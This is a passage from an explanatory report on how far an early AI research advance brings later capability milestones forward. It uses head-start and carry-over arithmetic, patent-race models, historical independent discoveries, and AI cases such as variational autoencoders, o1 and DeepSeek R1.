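# How far one early AI advance moves the advances that follow

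## What it means for one idea to arrive early

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods of building, training or running systems, which get more out of the same machines. Many research groups work on the same problems at once, so when one publishes a new method, another would often have found it months or years later. If a method comes six months sooner than it otherwise would have, how much sooner does everything after it come?

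Paul Christiano's work at the AI company OpenAI was largely on training AI systems from human ratings of their answers. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he guessed that his years there had made powerful AI arrive perhaps a few days earlier. Conjecture, another AI company, replied in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that small steps taken slightly early can have large effects later, even if someone else would eventually have taken them.

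Neither side worked out dates step by step. Doing so takes a few terms.

### The terms

Capability means what an AI system can do. AI agents, for example, are systems that carry out multi-step work on their own. By early 2026 they could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

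A milestone is a stated level of capability, or a stated later discovery, whose date one can compare between two courses of events. It should be specific, such as "reliably finishes half-hour programming tasks." Two observers could date a vague milestone like "is good at programming" a year apart, because leading systems, as Bengio and colleagues also point out, do well at some hard tasks and fail at easier ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that two common careful measures, the length of task a system can complete and an index of capabilities, also have flaws. If the date of a milestone is uncertain by three months, nobody will be able to detect a two-month effect on it.

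Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run a system, and increasing it is one way to raise capability. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade.

The other is algorithmic progress, which means better methods that reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. It has much the same effect as buying more machines. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed for a given capability. One simple measure they use is the compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. That took 700 times less compute in 2026 than in 2019, or roughly a 2.5-fold improvement each year. Other estimates are far higher, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. The estimates probably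 differ partly because they measure different things. Cunningham and colleagues say that a fuller accounting than theirs would include what models can do beyond predicting text, and the fact that some methods help only at large scale.

Research effort is the people, money and compute that go into finding new ideas. Compute is included because researchers have to run experiments to learn whether a method works, so the same machines can train a bigger model today or test ideas for a better one next year. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how much computation went into a range of individual innovations.

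The baseline path is the set of dates at which the milestones would have come without the early advance. It includes the idea itself, at a later date. Nobody observes this path, so every claim about how much an idea sped things up is partly a claim about what those dates would have been. The head start is the number of months by which the idea arrives earlier than on the baseline path.

An idea's head start is how much earlier it arrives than it would have otherwise, which is separate from the idea's size. Suppose a method halves the compute that a given capability requires. That saving equals about nine months of ordinary progress if algorithmic efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, or about two months if it improves 60-fold a year. The head start may be only a week for a method worth nine months of progress, if a rival group was about to publish it, and three years for a minor trick that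 no one else would have looked for sooner.

### Three things that could happen next

In an invented example, an idea is due in month 12 on the baseline path, but a group finds it in month 6, a head start of six months. Two later milestones are due in months 24 and 48. At least three outcomes are possible.

| Path | Idea | First milestone | Second milestone | Time gained at each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
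| Baseline path | month 12 | month 24 | month 48 | |
| Isolated advance | month 6 | month 24 | month 48 | 0 and 0 months |
| Equal shift | month 6 | month 18 | month 42 | 6 and 6 months |
| Speedup | month 6 | month 15 | month 33 | 9 and 15 months |

In an isolated advance, the idea arrives early but no later milestone moves. This can happen even with a useful idea if the next milestone depends on something else. Suppose the idea arrives in month 6 instead of month 12, but the first milestone needs a data centre that opens in month 23. Between months 6 and 12, AI systems are better than they would have been, and people may benefit from that. From month 12 on, the baseline path has the idea too, and the two paths are the same.

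In an equal shift, every later milestone comes earlier by the same interval as the idea did. If the idea arrives six months early, so does every milestone after it.

In a speedup, the rate of progress rises and stays higher, so later milestones gain more time. The two milestones come 12 and 36 months after the idea on the baseline path, but 9 and 27 months after it in the last row, because work following the idea goes a third faster. Each milestone arrives earlier by the original six months plus a quarter of its baseline wait, which is 6 + 3 = 9 months for the first and 6 + 9 = 15 months for the second.

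Carry-over, the time gained at a later milestone divided by the head start, puts these outcomes on one scale. It is 0 at both milestones for the isolated advance and 1 at both for the equal shift. For the speedup, it is 9/6 = 1.5 at the first milestone and 15/6 = 2.5 at the second. Because an idea's carry-over can vary by milestone, a single figure for it makes sense only if the figure is the same at every milestone.

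Most real cases presumably fall between the rows. If the milestones came in months 21 and 47, the time gained would be three months and one month, and the carry-over would be 0.5 and about 0.17. One would expect partial carry-over when the idea removes some of the obstacles to a milestone but not others. Carry-over may shrink for later milestones, as it does here, if other work gradually makes the head start irrelevant. It could even be negative if the early idea drew people away from work that a later milestone needed.

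It is hard to tell the rows apart by the date of the near milestone. The equal shift and the speedup place it only three months apart, in month 15 or 18, which is well within the error on dating most AI milestones. They place the second milestone nine months apart, but by then four years of other events could also have moved the date.

### Shifting a curve and squeezing it

The philosopher Toby Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* shows the difference between an equal shift and a speedup geometrically. Ord draws a curve, v(t), for the value of humanity's existence at each moment t, counted from the present, and asks how an action today could change the rest of the curve. Most of his chapter concerns whether such changes make the future better, which depends partly on whether they also bring forward humanity's end. Only the geometry matters here, and v(t) stands for the state of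 AI at time t.

Ord's "advancement" moves the whole future curve to the left by a fixed interval δ:

v*(t) = v(t + δ)

The starred curve is the new one. At any moment, the world is where it would otherwise have been δ later. A milestone due at time T now comes at T − δ, however distant T is. This is the equal shift in the toy example, where δ = 6 months. Taken literally, the formula makes the curve jump at time zero. Ord presumes that in reality it would climb to the new level over a period similar to δ, and he treats the difference as small.

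His "speed-up" compresses the future curve horizontally by a factor γ:

v*(t) = v(γ · t)

If progress is γ = 1.01 times as fast, humanity does in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. A milestone that would have taken T years now takes T/γ, so it arrives T × (1 − 1/γ) years earlier, a gain that grows with T.

Ord also gives a formula for a curve that is both shifted and squeezed: v*(t) = v(γ · t + δ). The last row of the table is an example, with δ = 6, γ = 4/3, and time counted from month 6, when the idea arrives. The first milestone, originally due 18 months after that point, comes when 4t/3 + 6 = 18, so t = 9, which is month 15. The second, originally due 42 months after it, comes at t = 27, which is month 33.

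This row is still somewhat doubtful, because the idea also arrives on the baseline path, in month 12, and from then on would presumably affect the pace of research in the same way. This is why Ord holds that bringing forward a speed-up that was bound to happen is only an advancement.

It is a strong claim that one idea shifts every later milestone equally. Ord means an equal shift to correspond roughly to advancing every kind of progress by the same interval, and he says that moving all of human progress forward by one year might take something comparable to a year's effort from everyone alive. By the same reasoning, moving every later AI milestone forward by six months would take about six months of the whole field's output. One idea rarely contributes that much, but it could still produce the shift if later work depended on it and researchers could do nothing useful until it arrived. How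 often research is like that is one of the main things in dispute. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) raises the opposite possibility, that if only some domains move ahead, the others may hold them back. Ord's chapter allows for this kind of fading by multiplying the shift by a curve that starts at 1 and declines over time, and a similar curve describes an early AI advance that carries over only partially to later ones.

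If an early idea lifts an exponential curve without changing its growth rate, every later level arrives early by the same amount of time. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every year, and an early idea raises it by 10 percent at once. The difference in height between the new curve and the old one also doubles every year, which looks dramatic on a graph. But a 10 percent lift equals about 0.14 of a doubling, so every later level comes about seven weeks early, next year and in twenty years alike. Conjecture illustrates its argument with an early lift to an exponential curve and concludes that catastrophe could come significantly earlier. Exponential growth alone does not support that conclusion, because a slight lift at the same growth rate moves later dates only slightly. For the dates to move by more, the early idea must also raise the growth rate, which needs a separate argument.

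### How early, and how much of it lasts

The time gained at a milestone is the head start multiplied by the carry-over. Discussions of a particular advance often mix up the two. In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, for instance, people switch between arguing about whether another laboratory would soon have built the same thing and about how much the investment that followed sped up everything else.

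The size of a head start and how much of it carries over are separate questions. A three-month gain at some milestone might be a three-month head start that carried over in full, or a year's head start of which a quarter carried over. The claim that "others would have found it within weeks" is only about the head start. If it is right, an equal shift can move later dates by weeks at most, though a speedup could still move distant ones by more. Saying that "the next system needed far more than this one method" is a claim about carry-over, and it can be true even of an idea that came five years early.

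The head start and the carry-over also require different evidence. To estimate the head start, we need to know how many teams were working on the problem, how close they were to solving it, and how far apart in time independent discoveries of the same idea tend to fall. To estimate the carry-over, we need to know what the later milestones depended on and how research effort responded to the early arrival. The gain is the product of the two, so their uncertainties multiply. If the head start is between 2 and 12 months and the carry-over is between 0.1 and 1, the gain is between six days and a year, and better evidence on only one of them would still leave most of that range possible.

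The discussion below covers the head start first, because it depends on the fewest assumptions about the rest of the field, and then carry-over.

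## Discovery as a race, and how long the idea would have waited

A simple model, in which independent teams search for the same idea, gives an expected value for the head start.

### Searching at a constant rate

Let h be one team's discovery rate, meaning its chance per year of finding the idea, given that nobody has found it yet, and let H be the combined rate of all the other teams. A rate can be above 1 because it measures chance per unit of time. For example, H = 2 a year means a chance of about 0.55 percent each day. Events that arrive at a steady average rate, regardless of what has already happened, form a Poisson process, so the model is a Poisson race.

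To get the chance that the others have still not found the idea after t years, cut the t years into n short slices. The others fail in any one slice with probability 1 − Ht/n, and in all of them with probability (1 − Ht/n)ⁿ. As the slices shrink, this approaches

P(wait longer than t) = e^(−Ht)

With H = 2, there is a 13.5 percent chance that the idea is still missing after a year. The average wait is the area under this curve, which is 1/H, or six months here.

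When the rate of discovery is constant, the time already spent searching does not affect the time remaining. Suppose the other teams have searched for s years and found nothing. The chance that they need more than t further years is e^(−H(s+t)) / e^(−Hs) = e^(−Ht), which does not depend on s. Similarly, someone who has rolled a die twenty times without a six is no closer to getting one. So if a team finds the idea today, the others would have needed another 1/H years on average, whether they started last week or five years ago.

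That is the expected head start for a team that has just found an idea. The median is somewhat shorter, 4.2 months when H = 2, because a few long waits pull up the average. The claim that others would have found an idea within about three weeks implies that H was around 17 a year.

### What one more team adds

A team deciding whether to join the search doesn't know that it will win. Without it, the idea arrives after 1/H years on average. With it, the rates add, since the chance that somebody succeeds on a given day is very nearly the sum of the separate chances, and the idea arrives after 1/(H + h) years. The expected gain is

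1/H − 1/(H + h) = h/(H + h) × 1/H

The right-hand side is the extra team's chance of winning multiplied by the expected wait for the next finder. In this model, the extra team changes nothing if another team wins. If the extra team wins, it saves the time the others would still have needed. That time averages 1/H no matter when the win comes, because the others' waiting time is memoryless.

Suppose other teams would together find the idea at a rate of H = 2 a year, and one more team joins with a rate of h = 0.2 a year. The new team finds it first with probability 0.2/2.2, or about 9 percent, and if it does, the others would have taken another six months on average. Joining therefore shortens the expected wait by about 0.55 months, from 6 months to 5.45. A team that has just found the idea can fairly claim to have brought it forward by about six months, but one still deciding whether to join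 should expect to bring it forward by about two weeks.

The expected gain falls quickly as competition increases. If the other teams' rate doubles to 4 a year, the newcomer's chance of winning and the wait it would save by winning both fall by about half, so the expected gain drops to about four days.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on valuing research into problems of unknown difficulty, reached a similar result without assuming a race. He argued that if nobody does a piece of research now, somebody usually does it later. An extra dollar then brings the solution forward by 1/R years, where R is what others spend on the problem in the year they would have solved it. Suppose a discovery takes 1 unit of work, the other teams do 2 units a year and the extra team does 0.2. The discovery comes after 5.45 months, when the extra team has done 0.09 units.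 The others would have needed 0.55 months to do that work, so the gain is the same as the average gain in the race. In Cotton-Barratt's version, though, everyone's work adds up and the extra team always saves a little time, while in the race it usually saves nothing and occasionally saves months.

### When nobody knows the rate

So far we have treated H as known, but it never is. Suppose H is equally likely to be 1 or 3 a year. The expected wait is 12 months in the first case and 4 in the second, which averages to 8. If H were known to be 2, the average of the two rates, the expected wait would be 6 months. Uncertainty about H always raises the expected wait above what the average rate implies, because slow rates lengthen the wait more than fast rates shorten it.

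The effect is larger when H might be close to zero. The gamma distribution is a standard way of describing uncertainty about a positive quantity. With shape 2 and scale parameter 1, counting rates per year, it again gives H an average of 2, with about a 9 percent chance that H is below 0.5 and about the same chance that it is above 4. Averaging e^(−Ht) over this distribution gives

P(wait longer than t) = 1/(1 + t)²

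| | H is exactly 2 a year | H is uncertain, averaging 2 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 4.2 months | 5.0 months (0.41 years) |
| Mean wait | 6 months | 12 months |
| Chance of waiting more than 1 year | 13.5% | 25% |
| Chance of waiting more than 3 years | 0.25% | 6.25% |

The naive estimate of the mean wait, 1 divided by the average rate, is half a year. The true mean is a full year, mostly because of the few cases in which almost nobody else would have found the idea. The median hardly changes.

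Uncertainty about H also makes the expected wait depend on how long the other teams have already searched. If the gamma distribution describes what one believed when the search began, and the other teams have since failed for s years, the expected further wait is 1 + s years, or three years after two years of failure. The wait grows because their failure is evidence that H was low all along, not because they have become worse at searching.

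A mistake about the rate H matters most for ideas that nobody else seemed close to. The wait is six months at H = 2 and three months at H = 4, so confusing those rates makes little difference. But the wait is two years at H = 0.5 and ten years at H = 0.1, and an outside observer could hardly tell those two rates apart. The rate was fairly clearly low for superconductivity, which Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered in Leiden in 1911 by cooling mercury with liquid helium. No other laboratory could make liquid helium until 1923.

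Uncertainty about H also raises the expected gain from adding a team, but by how much depends on why H is uncertain. In the gamma example, if the extra team's rate is 0.2 a year whatever H is, the expected gain is about 3.6 months, against 0.55 when H is known. The team is more likely to win when H is low, which is when winning saves the most time. If instead H is uncertain because the idea may be easy or hard for everyone, so that the team's rate is always a tenth of H, its chance of winning is 9 percent whatever H is, and the expected gain is only 1.1 months.

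People disagree about famous discoveries for much the same reason. The opening post of *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, advises researchers who want to make a difference to study discoveries that nobody else was near. A commenter doubted that anyone can identify them. The fields of Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, and Einstein may have been ready for what they found, in which case their success is evidence that H was high. Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity look like a clearer case of a discovery nobody else was near, since others rediscovered them only decades later. But the commenter said that Mendel's work seems to have had little effect, because hardly anyone noticed it until then. A field's head start begins when others can use the idea, which may be long after someone first has it.

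### What the patent-race papers asked

The model comes from economists who study patent races. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, asked how much competition is best for innovation. The tradition of Adam Smith favours competition, whereas Joseph Schumpeter had argued that firms innovate because they hope for a temporary monopoly. In Loury's model, identical firms each pay a sum up front for a constant discovery rate, and the first to succeed takes the whole reward. He found that when there are more firms, each spends less, but the first discovery still comes sooner. Each firm also spends more than is best for society, because it ignores how its spending lowers its rivals' chances of winning.

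Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reply also titled *Market Structure And Innovation*, replaced the single payment at the start with spending that continues until some firm makes the discovery. With that change, each firm spends more when it has more rivals.

The disagreement between the two papers matters for the gain from adding a team, though neither was about how long a particular idea would have waited. The formula assumes H stays fixed when the team joins. If rivals respond by cutting back, as in Loury's model, and H falls from 2 to 1.9, the gain shrinks from 0.55 to 0.29 months. If they work harder, as in Lee and Wilde's, and H rises to 2.1, the gain grows to 0.78 months. Cotton-Barratt also assumed that others would not respond, and warned that the assumption could fail in either direction.

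A stronger objection is that rivals may drop out altogether. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues pointed out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that with constant discovery rates nobody can ever pull ahead, so it isn't really a race. They let a firm's discovery rate rise with its experience. If two firms would both lose money by competing to the end, and the later starter can never catch up in experience, the later starter gives up at once, even if it started only a moment later. In a two-stage version, a firm that is behind may keep going because it could finish the first stage before the leader, after which its discovery rate jumps.

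If rivals drop out in this way, it can look as though nobody else was pursuing an idea when others had left it to the leader. On the baseline path, without that leader, some of them would have kept searching, so counting only the rivals still active at the time of discovery underestimates H and overestimates the wait. It is unclear how much this matters in AI research, because the argument assumes that the prize goes mostly to the first finder, and a laboratory that is second to find a better training method can still use it.

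### Which way the other assumptions err

The constant rate is often the model's weakest assumption. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, calls the model "memory-less" and thinks it may be a reasonable approximation in some industries, but not where past work makes success more likely now. If the others were getting closer, 1/H calculated from their current rate overstates the wait. Suppose their rate is 2 a year, and a tool due in three months will raise it to 8. The expected wait is then about 3.3 months, not the 6 months that 1/H gives. Rates can jump like this when a missing prerequisite arrives. 1/H understates the wait if H is a long-run average and the others still lack something essential, as physicists outside Leiden lacked liquid helium.

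Research teams also tend to follow the same fashions, so their searches are not independent. According to *On the Direction of Innovation*, each researcher who enters a line of work makes those already in it worse off, and "hot" lines are not necessarily the ones with the most valuable discoveries. Ten teams trying the same few approaches will find less than ten times what one would, so adding up their separate rates overstates H and understates the wait. Fashion also makes any average for the whole field misleading. Suppose half the ideas lie in a fashionable area, where H is 3.8 a year, and half lie outside it, where H is 0.2. The average H is 2, which implies a wait of six months, but ideas in the fashionable area would have waited about three months and the rest about five years.

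Near-substitutes shorten the wait, because later milestones usually depend on what an idea lets people do, and a different idea may do the same job. Gilbert notes that firms can legally invent around a patent, which is possible only because there is often another way. If the others would find the same method at a rate of 2 a year and an equally good alternative at a rate of 1 a year, the relevant H is 3 and the expected wait is four months. An alternative that does only part of the job shortens the wait for only that part.

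Hidden teams make H higher than it looks, so an outsider who counts only the visible teams will overestimate the time to the next discovery. But if the next team to find the idea would also have kept it secret, the field as a whole would have had to wait longer. Suppose H is 2 a year and only half of that comes from teams that would publish. The next discovery is then six months away on average, but the next published one is a year away. For a milestone that needs the whole field to have the idea, a year is the better figure.

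Finally, publication hides the dates needed to test any of this, because rivals have little reason to keep looking for an idea once it is public. Gilbert gives a simple case in which firms that share a new process would compete away all the profit from it, so no sensible firm tries to be second. Cotton-Barratt counts the effort this frees for other problems as a separate benefit. It isn't part of the head start, but it may help researchers reach later milestones.

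When rivals stop working after the first discovery, the record also misrepresents how close they were. Suppose H is 2 a year, so the true average wait for another team is six months for every idea. Suppose also that rivals stop within a month of the first discovery because by then they have read about it. Another team finishes in that month only about 15 percent of the time, and when one does, it is about two weeks behind on average. The recorded gaps therefore make rivals look two weeks away, while the other 85 percent of ideas appear to have had a single discoverer, as if nobody else was close.

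## Measured gaps between independent discoveries

For about a century, scholars have collected cases in which people working separately made the same discovery. If the second finder worked independently, the gap between the two dates is one sample of how much later the discovery would have come without the first finder. But disputes between patent applicants suggest a delay of less than a year, whereas patent examiners' rejections suggest one of more than a century. Much of the difference comes from which ideas get into each collection.

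### Lists of famous cases

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. For example, four astronomers found sunspots in 1611, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both arrived at the telephone in 1876. Most of the independent finders were within a few years of each other, though Immanuel Kant proposed in 1755 that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, 41 years before Pierre-Simon Laplace did. Ogburn and Thomas thought that inventions become more or less inevitable once their components exist, as the electric railway did once railways and electric motors were in use.

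The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, objects that lists of independent discoveries show only that such discoveries are possible. Measuring how common they are would also require counting the discoveries made only once. The lists also understate the average gap, because they leave out ideas that nobody else would have found for a century.

*Behavior Patterns of Scientists* (Merton, 1970) describes a sample of 264 multiple discoveries that the sociologist Robert Merton and Elinor Barber examined in detail. Of the 36 from before 1700, 92 percent led to a strenuous fight over who was first. The share was 72 percent in the eighteenth century and 33 percent in the first half of the twentieth. Merton attributes the decline to scientists coming to expect rivals, which made them slower to assume that a parallel discovery was stolen. These fights make the older dates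 hard to use, because if one side did copy the other, the gap between their dates measures only how fast news travelled. We can't rely on the verdicts either. When Newton and Leibniz both claimed the calculus, Newton packed the committee judging the dispute with his supporters and anonymously wrote the preface to one of its reports.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. If two teams tried and both succeeded, the idea was probably easy, but if fifty tried and two succeeded, it was hard and might have taken years longer with half as many teams.

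The psychologist Dean Simonton pooled Ogburn and Thomas's list with several others, which gave him 1,546 cases. *Convergence*, a chapter of Kevin Kelly's book *What Technology Wants*, describes what he did with them. He counted how many discoveries had two finders, how many had three, and so on up to six, and the proportions matched a Poisson distribution. That is the pattern one expects when many people each have a small, independent chance of success. If an idea has μ finders on average, the chance that it has exactly k is

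P(k) = e^(−μ) · μ^k / k!

Discoveries with three finders should then be μ/3 times as common as those with two. This ratio gives an estimate of μ even though the lists contain no ideas with one finder or none. If three-finder discoveries were a third as common as two-finder ones, μ would be 1, and 37 percent of ideas would never have a finder, 37 percent would have one, and 26 percent would have two or more.

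*Convergence* treats the result as support for the view that inventions are inevitable. The support is weak, since with μ = 1 more than a third of possible ideas are never discovered. Compilers also probably notice a discovery with five claimants more easily than one with two, which would make μ look too high. The fit uses no dates, so the same proportions could occur whether the gaps were a month or thirty years. Simonton found that the gap between the first and last finder has shrunk over the centuries. Some of that decrease may be real, but there has also been less time for a late second finder of a recent discovery to appear.

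### How often a rival gets there first

It is better to start with all the projects in a field, including those nobody else was working on. Clancy reviews several studies that do this. In the spring of 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and 63 percent said they had been scooped, meaning they had lost a discovery to someone else, at least once. (*Convergence* gives 1,718 respondents and 62 percent.) But only 1.2 percent said it had already happened to their current project. Clancy assumes that people were on average halfway through their projects and doubles this to about 2.5 percent per project. This is compatible with the 63 percent, because someone who does forty projects, each with a 2.5 percent risk, has a 64 percent chance of being scooped at least once.

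In most fields, a team that loses a race drops the project and leaves no record of it. Structural biology is an exception, which Hill and Stein (2025) studied in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*. Journals require structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, to deposit each finished structure in the Protein Data Bank before publication. The database keeps the structure hidden until its release, usually two to six months later. When two teams deposit the same structure before either can see the other's, they have almost certainly found it independently.

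Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races, involving about 5 percent of 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017. A team had about a 3 percent chance of losing to a rival between submitting its paper and publishing it. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who estimated that chance at 27 percent on average. *Convergence* calls scientists' own impressions by far the strongest evidence that simultaneous discovery is everywhere, but in this field their estimates of the risk of losing to a rival were about nine times too high.

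Clancy uses figures like these to estimate how long an abandoned idea would wait. If others have a 2 to 3 percent chance of publishing the idea during a one-year project, and the same chance in every later year, there is a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody has published it after twenty years. In the race model, where the average wait is 1/H, this corresponds to an H of about 0.025 a year and an average wait of about forty years.

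That estimate depends heavily on how long the risk took to build up. If projects take two years, the average wait doubles to about eighty years. The 3 percent figure for protein research covers only the months between submission and publication. If that period averages four months, H is about 0.09 a year and the average wait is eleven years.

### From 8 percent a decade to 120 years

Clancy also estimates that later inventors reinvent up to about 8 percent of patented inventions within a decade. In a sample of 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007, examiners used about 14 percent to reject a later application, filed between 2008 and 2017, as not new. Many applicants get past such a rejection by narrowing their claims. Using separate data, Clancy estimates that at most 57 percent of these rejections could have blocked the whole application, and 57 percent of 14 percent is about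 8 percent.

If the chance that nobody reinvents something in ten years is 92 percent, then e^(−10H) = 0.92, and

H = −ln(0.92)/10 ≈ 0.0083 a year

That gives an average wait of about 120 years. Clancy hesitates to rely much on the 8 percent, and there are good reasons not to apply the 120-year average to an important AI idea.

Most patents are minor, and few people would look for the same thing, but important problems attract more rivals. In the protein data, the most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins solved by several teams received 26 citations in the next five years, compared with 17 for proteins solved by one team. If the discovery rate for a median protein were 0.025 a year, which is probably too high, and rates rose in proportion to submissions, the most popular proteins would have a rate of 1.25 a year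 and an average wait of under ten months.

Near-substitutes would shorten the wait, but the 8 percent also leaves them out because an examiner checks only whether a later application claims the same invention.

Clancy's 8 percent may be too low for the baseline path, where the idea is still unpublished, because it comes from years in which anyone could look the patent up and stop searching. Publication seems to deter some inventors. When the US patent office began publishing applications after 18 months, instead of waiting until it granted the patent, the number of later applications that clashed with pending ones fell by 5 to 15 percent. The 8 percent could also be too high, because some of the supposed reinventors may have seen the patent and tried to design around it.

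### When news did not travel

Wars have occasionally kept discoveries from spreading, which comes closer to the baseline path. Clancy describes research on the First World War, when scientists on one side had trouble getting the other side's journals and cited its work far less. The titles of the two sides' papers also grew less alike each year, which suggests that they drifted towards different problems. If ideas were simply in the air, the two sides should have gone on making the same discoveries. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed subjects that Americans had hardly touched. After communication reopened, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

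During the Second World War, teams of nuclear physicists in France, Germany and the Soviet Union, and three in the United States, each worked out the four-factor formula, which lets engineers calculate how much material a chain reaction needs. A Japanese team came close. *Convergence* takes this as a strong sign that the formula was inevitable at that time. That may be right, but these teams all had the same goal and could see what was missing, whereas most mathematicians choose their own problems. AI laboratories that compete on the same benchmarks are probably more like the nuclear teams, at least when they pursue a capability they all want. Four of the six teams regarded the formula as merely theoretical and did not build it into their experiments, so finding an idea early did not guarantee using it.

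### How far behind the runner-up was

Patent disputes measure the gap between independent discoveries most directly. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office had to determine who invented it first. According to *Convergence*, the economist Adam Jaffe found that in 45 percent of such disputes both sides could prove they had a working model within six months of each other, and in 70 percent within a year. Both numbers fit almost exactly if the second inventor arrives at a constant rate of 1.2 a year, since 1 − e^(−0.6) is 45 percent and 1 − e^(−1.2) is 70 percent. The average gap at that rate is ten months.

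The ten-month gap estimated from patent disputes is too short for inventions in general. A gap can be measured only if both inventors finished, and a dispute arises only if they applied close enough together for their applications to conflict. Most inventions had no runner-up whom the patent office would have noticed. Clancy counts 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014, equal to 0.02 percent of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications.

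Some researchers who might have made a discovery second are missing from the record because they gave up. In 1949 the mathematician Jacques Hadamard wrote that when he saw several others following the same line of work, he would sometimes drop it and investigate something else. Without them, he might have finished, and the record would contain another discovery date.

Losing teams that do finish also change their projects, which makes their dates unreliable for measuring the gap. Hill and Stein studied protein teams that had begun experiments but not yet deposited a structure when a rival published. These teams took 1.4 years longer to get from experiments to deposit than teams that lost after depositing. They tended to add more structures and more analysis of the protein's function, and they were more likely to build on the winner's results. Without a rival they might have finished a simpler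 paper much sooner, so the recorded gap could be too long. It could also be too short, if the winner's results helped them finish at all.

The gap also depends on how broadly one defines the idea. Edison had 23 predecessors if the invention is an electric bulb of any kind, and perhaps none if it is his particular design. The same problem will come up with AI, where two methods may count as one idea or two depending on the level of detail.

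### Gaps in AI

The variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data into a short code and to generate new examples from such codes, is one of the clearest double discoveries in AI. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling posted their paper on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra posted theirs, with the same central trick for training through a random step, on 16 January 2014. Kingma and Welling later wrote that the other group had worked independently. The papers appeared 27 days apart, so neither group can have sped up the arrival of the basic method by much more than a month. But we know about this case because both groups finished, so it is weak evidence of how often a second group is that close.

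Reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in many written steps before answering, are a different kind of case. OpenAI released the first widely available one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. It did not publish its method, but said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, and that results improved with more training and more thinking time. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after o1-preview, and Google released one fourteen weeks after o1-preview. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI's release, DeepSeek published R1, with a paper on how it had trained the model.

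The followers knew that the approach worked and roughly what it involved, so they presumably moved faster than they would have without the announcement. Four months therefore probably understates how long they would have needed on their own. Their work was also partly independent, since DeepSeek had published the reinforcement-learning method behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out. OpenAI must have had its model for some time before releasing it, so the gap between the two discoveries may have been longer than the four months between the releases.

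The research organisation Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. The average lag on its capabilities index has been four months since January 2026; an earlier Epoch AI analysis put it at three. The lag is longer for cyber capabilities, at six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. According to *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, which developers can't train on. If that applied to Epoch AI's index, the lag would be nearly eight months. The post adds that private tests may overstate the lag, because the outside companies that run open models for them may run them badly.

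This lag is a measure of how quickly other developers can match a system they have already seen. They can read published papers, use the closed model, and sometimes train on its answers. But even if they know every idea in it, they may need months to get enough compute. So the lag could be shorter or longer than the time an independent group would have needed to find any one of those ideas.

| Case | Gap | What the gap measures |
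|---|---|---|
| Two variational autoencoder papers, 2013–14 | 27 days | Independent discovery |
| o1-preview to DeepSeek's preview, 2024 | 10 weeks | Mostly imitation after an announcement |
| o1-preview to DeepSeek R1, 2024–25 | a little over 4 months | Mostly imitation after an announcement |
| Best closed to best open-weight models, 2026 | 4 months on average | Catching up with whole systems |

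### A range for a prominent AI idea

None of these gaps is an unbiased sample of how long a prominent AI idea would have waited, so any range involves some guessing. One way to combine them is to suppose that most such ideas have rivals close behind and a few have almost none. For the crowded ideas, we can use the rate of 1.2 a year from patent disputes. That is probably too high for inventions in general, but AI research is fast and many teams chase the same goals. For the others, we can use Clancy's illustrative figure for an important paper, a 10 percent chance each year that someone else publishes it, which makes H about 0.105. If four-fifths of prominent ideas are crowded, then

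P(wait longer than t) = 0.8 · e^(−1.2t) + 0.2 · e^(−0.105t)

With these numbers, there is a one in ten chance that the head start was under six weeks, an even chance that it was under about nine months, and a one in five chance that it was over 2.4 years. The average is about two and a half years, pulled up by the few ideas without close rivals. The result is sensitive to the share of prominent ideas that were crowded, and the four-fifths used here is a guess. If only half were crowded, the median would be about a year and seven months.

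If we know nothing else about a prominent AI idea, a head start of anywhere from a month to two or three years is plausible. We can often narrow that range. If several laboratories were openly working towards the same capability, the head start was probably months. If another group posted the same method a few weeks later, it was about that long. The longest head starts probably belong to ideas that are, in Clancy's words, "important in retrospect but not in prospect." Few people look for an idea that seems unpromising, and if the one person working on it gives up, it may take a very long time for anyone else to find it.

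## Growth equations in which every later date moves equally

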